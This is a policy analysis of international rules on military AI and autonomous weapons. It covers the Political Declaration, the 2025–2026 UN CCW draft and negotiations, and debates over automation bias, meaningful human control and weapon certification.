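More than 50 states support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to decision support systems such as Maven as well as to weapons. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias.

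Whether the training the declaration calls for would help depends on its type, and a state could satisfy the declaration with a lecture. In Bahner and colleagues' study, students who had practised with failures were much better prepared for an alarm's first failure than students who had only been told about them.

The declaration also calls for testing throughout a system's life. For systems that keep learning in use, states should check, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. This requirement is close to a check for silent degradation, but it does not cover a classifier whose code stays the same while the enemy changes its camouflage.

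### The UN draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has a separate line on automation bias, under which states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible". States should also provide understandable interfaces and train personnel in what the weapon can and cannot do in the expected circumstances.

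According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the group's chair replaced the earlier wording "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate" in the provisions on bias. Of these verbs, only "detect" implied measurement. To detect automation bias, a military has to show operators some wrong recommendations and count how many they follow, but it can claim to be preventing the bias without running any such test.

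States argued over these provisions at the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026. Ukraine asked for "must" instead of "should", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It reasoned that reducing bias is one of the precautions that attackers are already legally required to take. This is the best argument that a binding rule already exists. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A commander who knows that operators approve nearly every recommendation within seconds would find it hard to call that verification. But "feasible" is a standard of effort, and the protocol does not mention measuring how operators behave.

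The chair weakened another provision on 3 September. The December text asked states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair changed this to ensuring that the capabilities and limitations can be understood, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. He was right about the difficulty, but calibration measures actual understanding. A clear manual would satisfy the new wording even if nobody had read it.

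Negotiators made larger cuts in the final hours. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a press report that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours and deleted a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the adopted report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The line on automation bias may well have survived in some form, since Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions and Armenia had praised the draft's safeguards on bias the day before the group adopted the report.

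For calibration, the loss of "reliable" probably matters more than any change to the line on bias. An operator's trust can match a weapon's performance only if someone has measured that performance, and a duty to ensure reliability would have given states a reason to measure it. However, Australia and Singapore wanted to qualify the terms with words such as "adequately", and the United Kingdom pointed out that none of them has a distinct legal meaning. A requirement that weapons be "adequately reliable" might have changed very little if it specified no error rate or test conditions.

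### Which systems the draft covers

Much of the evidence on automation bias concerns people who approve or reject a system's recommendations, but the UN text does not cover many of these systems. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the agreed description, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that only proposes targets does not fit this description on its own. Critics have alleged automation bias most often over Lavender and Maven, but the text's provision on automation bias would probably not apply to these systems as reportedly used.

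The word "capable" widens the scope again. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. A missile battery with an automatic mode would therefore seem to be covered even while its crew approves each shot. EJIL: Talk! points out that a literal reading might also include sensors and analytical software, because they could feed data to an autonomous weapon. Whether Maven counted as part of a weapon might then depend on what it was connected to at the time.

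The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which marks the other boundary. It means a grouping that the people planning the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. Giving a weapon a general class of targets to choose from does not take it outside the description. The explanation leaves unclear how the phrase applies when the tanks in a chosen formation scatter before the drones arrive.

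### The November 2026 conference

The expert group's report went to a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the conference decides by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate.

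*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the proposal was to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions and restrictions were no longer included.

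The UN text therefore currently has no legal force. Even a binding protocol with the December wording would have required only an effort to counter automation bias. Türkiye said in September it regards even the provisions containing "must" as restating obligations states already have.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Political declaration | UN draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding within the Pentagon | None | None |
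| Automation bias | Not named | Training should mitigate it | States should prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" |
| Nearest thing to displayed accuracy | Feedback on the system's status | Documentation that defence personnel can audit | Understandable interfaces |
| Nearest thing to staged authorisation | Senior reviews before development and fielding | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | New review after significant changes to targeting functions |

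None of the three requires a display of verified accuracy, a measurement of operators' trust, or a test that operators must pass before they supervise a higher autonomy tier.

A rule could require states to measure performance without setting one error rate for every weapon. For each set of conditions, a state would record the weapon's verified accuracy, its operators' own estimates of that accuracy, and the share of planted errors the operators stopped in the time a real engagement allows. States would resist publishing these figures because an enemy could exploit a known weakness, such as poor performance in fog. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves. A rule could let states keep the figures secret and declare only that they had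 done the tests, but then outsiders could not tell a demanding test from an easy one.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. In its more demanding versions, a person must know enough about each attack to judge it and must be able to prevent it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of such control. Calibrated trust would be a large part of that understanding.

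Calibrated trust alone would not be enough to prevent mistaken attacks. Suppose an operator knows, correctly, that "hostile" labels in fog are right 75% of the time. Without a second sensor, the operator cannot tell which quarter of the labels are wrong, and can only fire on every target labeled "hostile" or on none. Even with a second sensor, an attack that lasts eight seconds may leave too little time to check it. And if the engagement rules require the crew to fire on every target labeled "hostile", the operator's doubts make no difference. Soldiers generally have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but an order to fire on a target that is probably hostile will rarely be manifestly unlawful.

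A simple model separates these obstacles:

share of wrong attacks stopped = s × t × r

where s is the share of wrong attacks that the operator suspects, t is the share of those that leave enough time to act, and r is the share of the remainder in which the operator has both the evidence and the authority to refuse. If s is 60%, t is 40% and r is 50%, the operator stops 12% of wrong attacks. Better calibration that raised s to 90% would bring the total to 18%. Doubling the time factor to 80% would bring it to 24% with no improvement in calibration at all.

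One proposal debated in September would have had people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore objected that threats to an air defence system arrive within seconds, so a person could not intervene meaningfully. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to the older wording, "human judgment and control", which it thought suggested continuous supervision. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, choose its settings, plan the mission and decide to activate it.

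The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s version of human control meets part of this objection. The ICRC told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. They can do so beforehand by limiting the area, duration and types of target. This gives the operator time to think, but the operator must predict how accurate the weapon will be in conditions that may change after launch.

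The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carried troops for a while and has gone back to carrying civilians. Even if a weapon recognised the bus perfectly, attacking it could be a grave error. A tank is far less likely to become civilian between launch and impact, so attacking one depends less on up-to-date information and on an operator's ability to doubt the machine. The restriction would not prevent errors by a classifier that mistakes tractors for tanks, and it was missing from the July 2026 draft.

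Better interfaces can give operators better information and save some time. Ioana Puscas's *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the interface as the means through which an operator understands and controls a weapon, and considers it together with training. But even an excellent interface cannot supply evidence that no sensor has collected, or give an operator permission to hold fire. The interface rules in the directive and the UN draft leave authority to the chain of command, and neither text protects an operator who delays an attack because of reasonable doubt.

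### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) for "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. People under pressure make many targeting mistakes, so a person's involvement does not guarantee a better decision. She would require developers to prove through rigorous testing that a weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances.

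Certifying the weapon deals with the shortage of time better than any form of supervision. An operator could not catch the weapon's mistakes within eight seconds, and certification does not depend on one doing so. Certification also requires a measured result, while none of the three texts requires one for operators. The evidence on automation bias partly supports her argument, because a person who approves nearly everything adds little protection.

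Testing whether a weapon makes fewer wrong decisions than people would take substantial work, but it is possible. If people make the wrong decision in 10% of cases and the weapon does so in 5%, it takes about 340 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the weapon is better, and that covers only one type of target in one set of conditions. Rarer errors need many more trials. People also have to face the same cases as the weapon, with the time and information they would have in combat, because almost any weapon will look better than people who are given a poor display.

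A certificate also rests on past tests, and an enemy who studies the weapon can look for conditions those tests left out. A commander still has to decide whether current conditions, such as fog and decoys, are close enough to the tested ones, and needs the authority to forbid the weapon's use. The commander can over-trust the certificate just as an operator can over-trust a label. Certification therefore moves the calibration problem from the operator to the commander, who at least has more time. It would be a real improvement for air defence at sea, where targets are distinctive and crews otherwise have no time to check. It is less convincing for strikes on buildings, where the hard part is knowing who is inside.

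### What air defence has made normal

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, doubts that formal texts set the standard for human control. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), she and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation in air defence have already reduced what militaries expect of a human operator. Crews understand less about how the system chooses targets, are less aware of the situation around them, and have less time to deliberate. Each change was a practical response to faster threats, and no government announced a lower standard. Over time, though, an operator who can do little more than watch and approve has come to count as being in control.

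Of the three positions, this one best explains why a calibrated operator may be unable to refuse. Engineers and commanders built the shortage of time and information into the job. The process that Bode and Watts describe also occurred in the September talks. Singapore used the speed of air defence to argue against a general duty to preserve human intervention, although most autonomous weapons could be designed for slower tasks. The ICRC used existing practice for the opposite purpose, arguing that militaries already limit where and for how long they use such weapons, so states should have no difficulty accepting those limits as rules.

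It is harder to establish that human control has declined than that operators have too little of it today. Showing a decline would require knowing how often the crews of older, more manual systems recognised and stopped a wrong engagement. Crews also made serious mistakes in the past, as on USS *Vincennes*. Practice does not always move toward less control, either. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a Pentagon task force recommended giving operators more control.

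Bode and Watts's argument implies that if states at the 2027 and 2028 talks define adequate control by what air defence crews do now, those crews will meet the standard however few errors they can stop. To avoid this, states could first measure how many planted errors crews stop at different engagement speeds. They could then decide which tasks leave a person enough time to count as a safeguard, and which need a certified weapon with tight limits on where it may be used.
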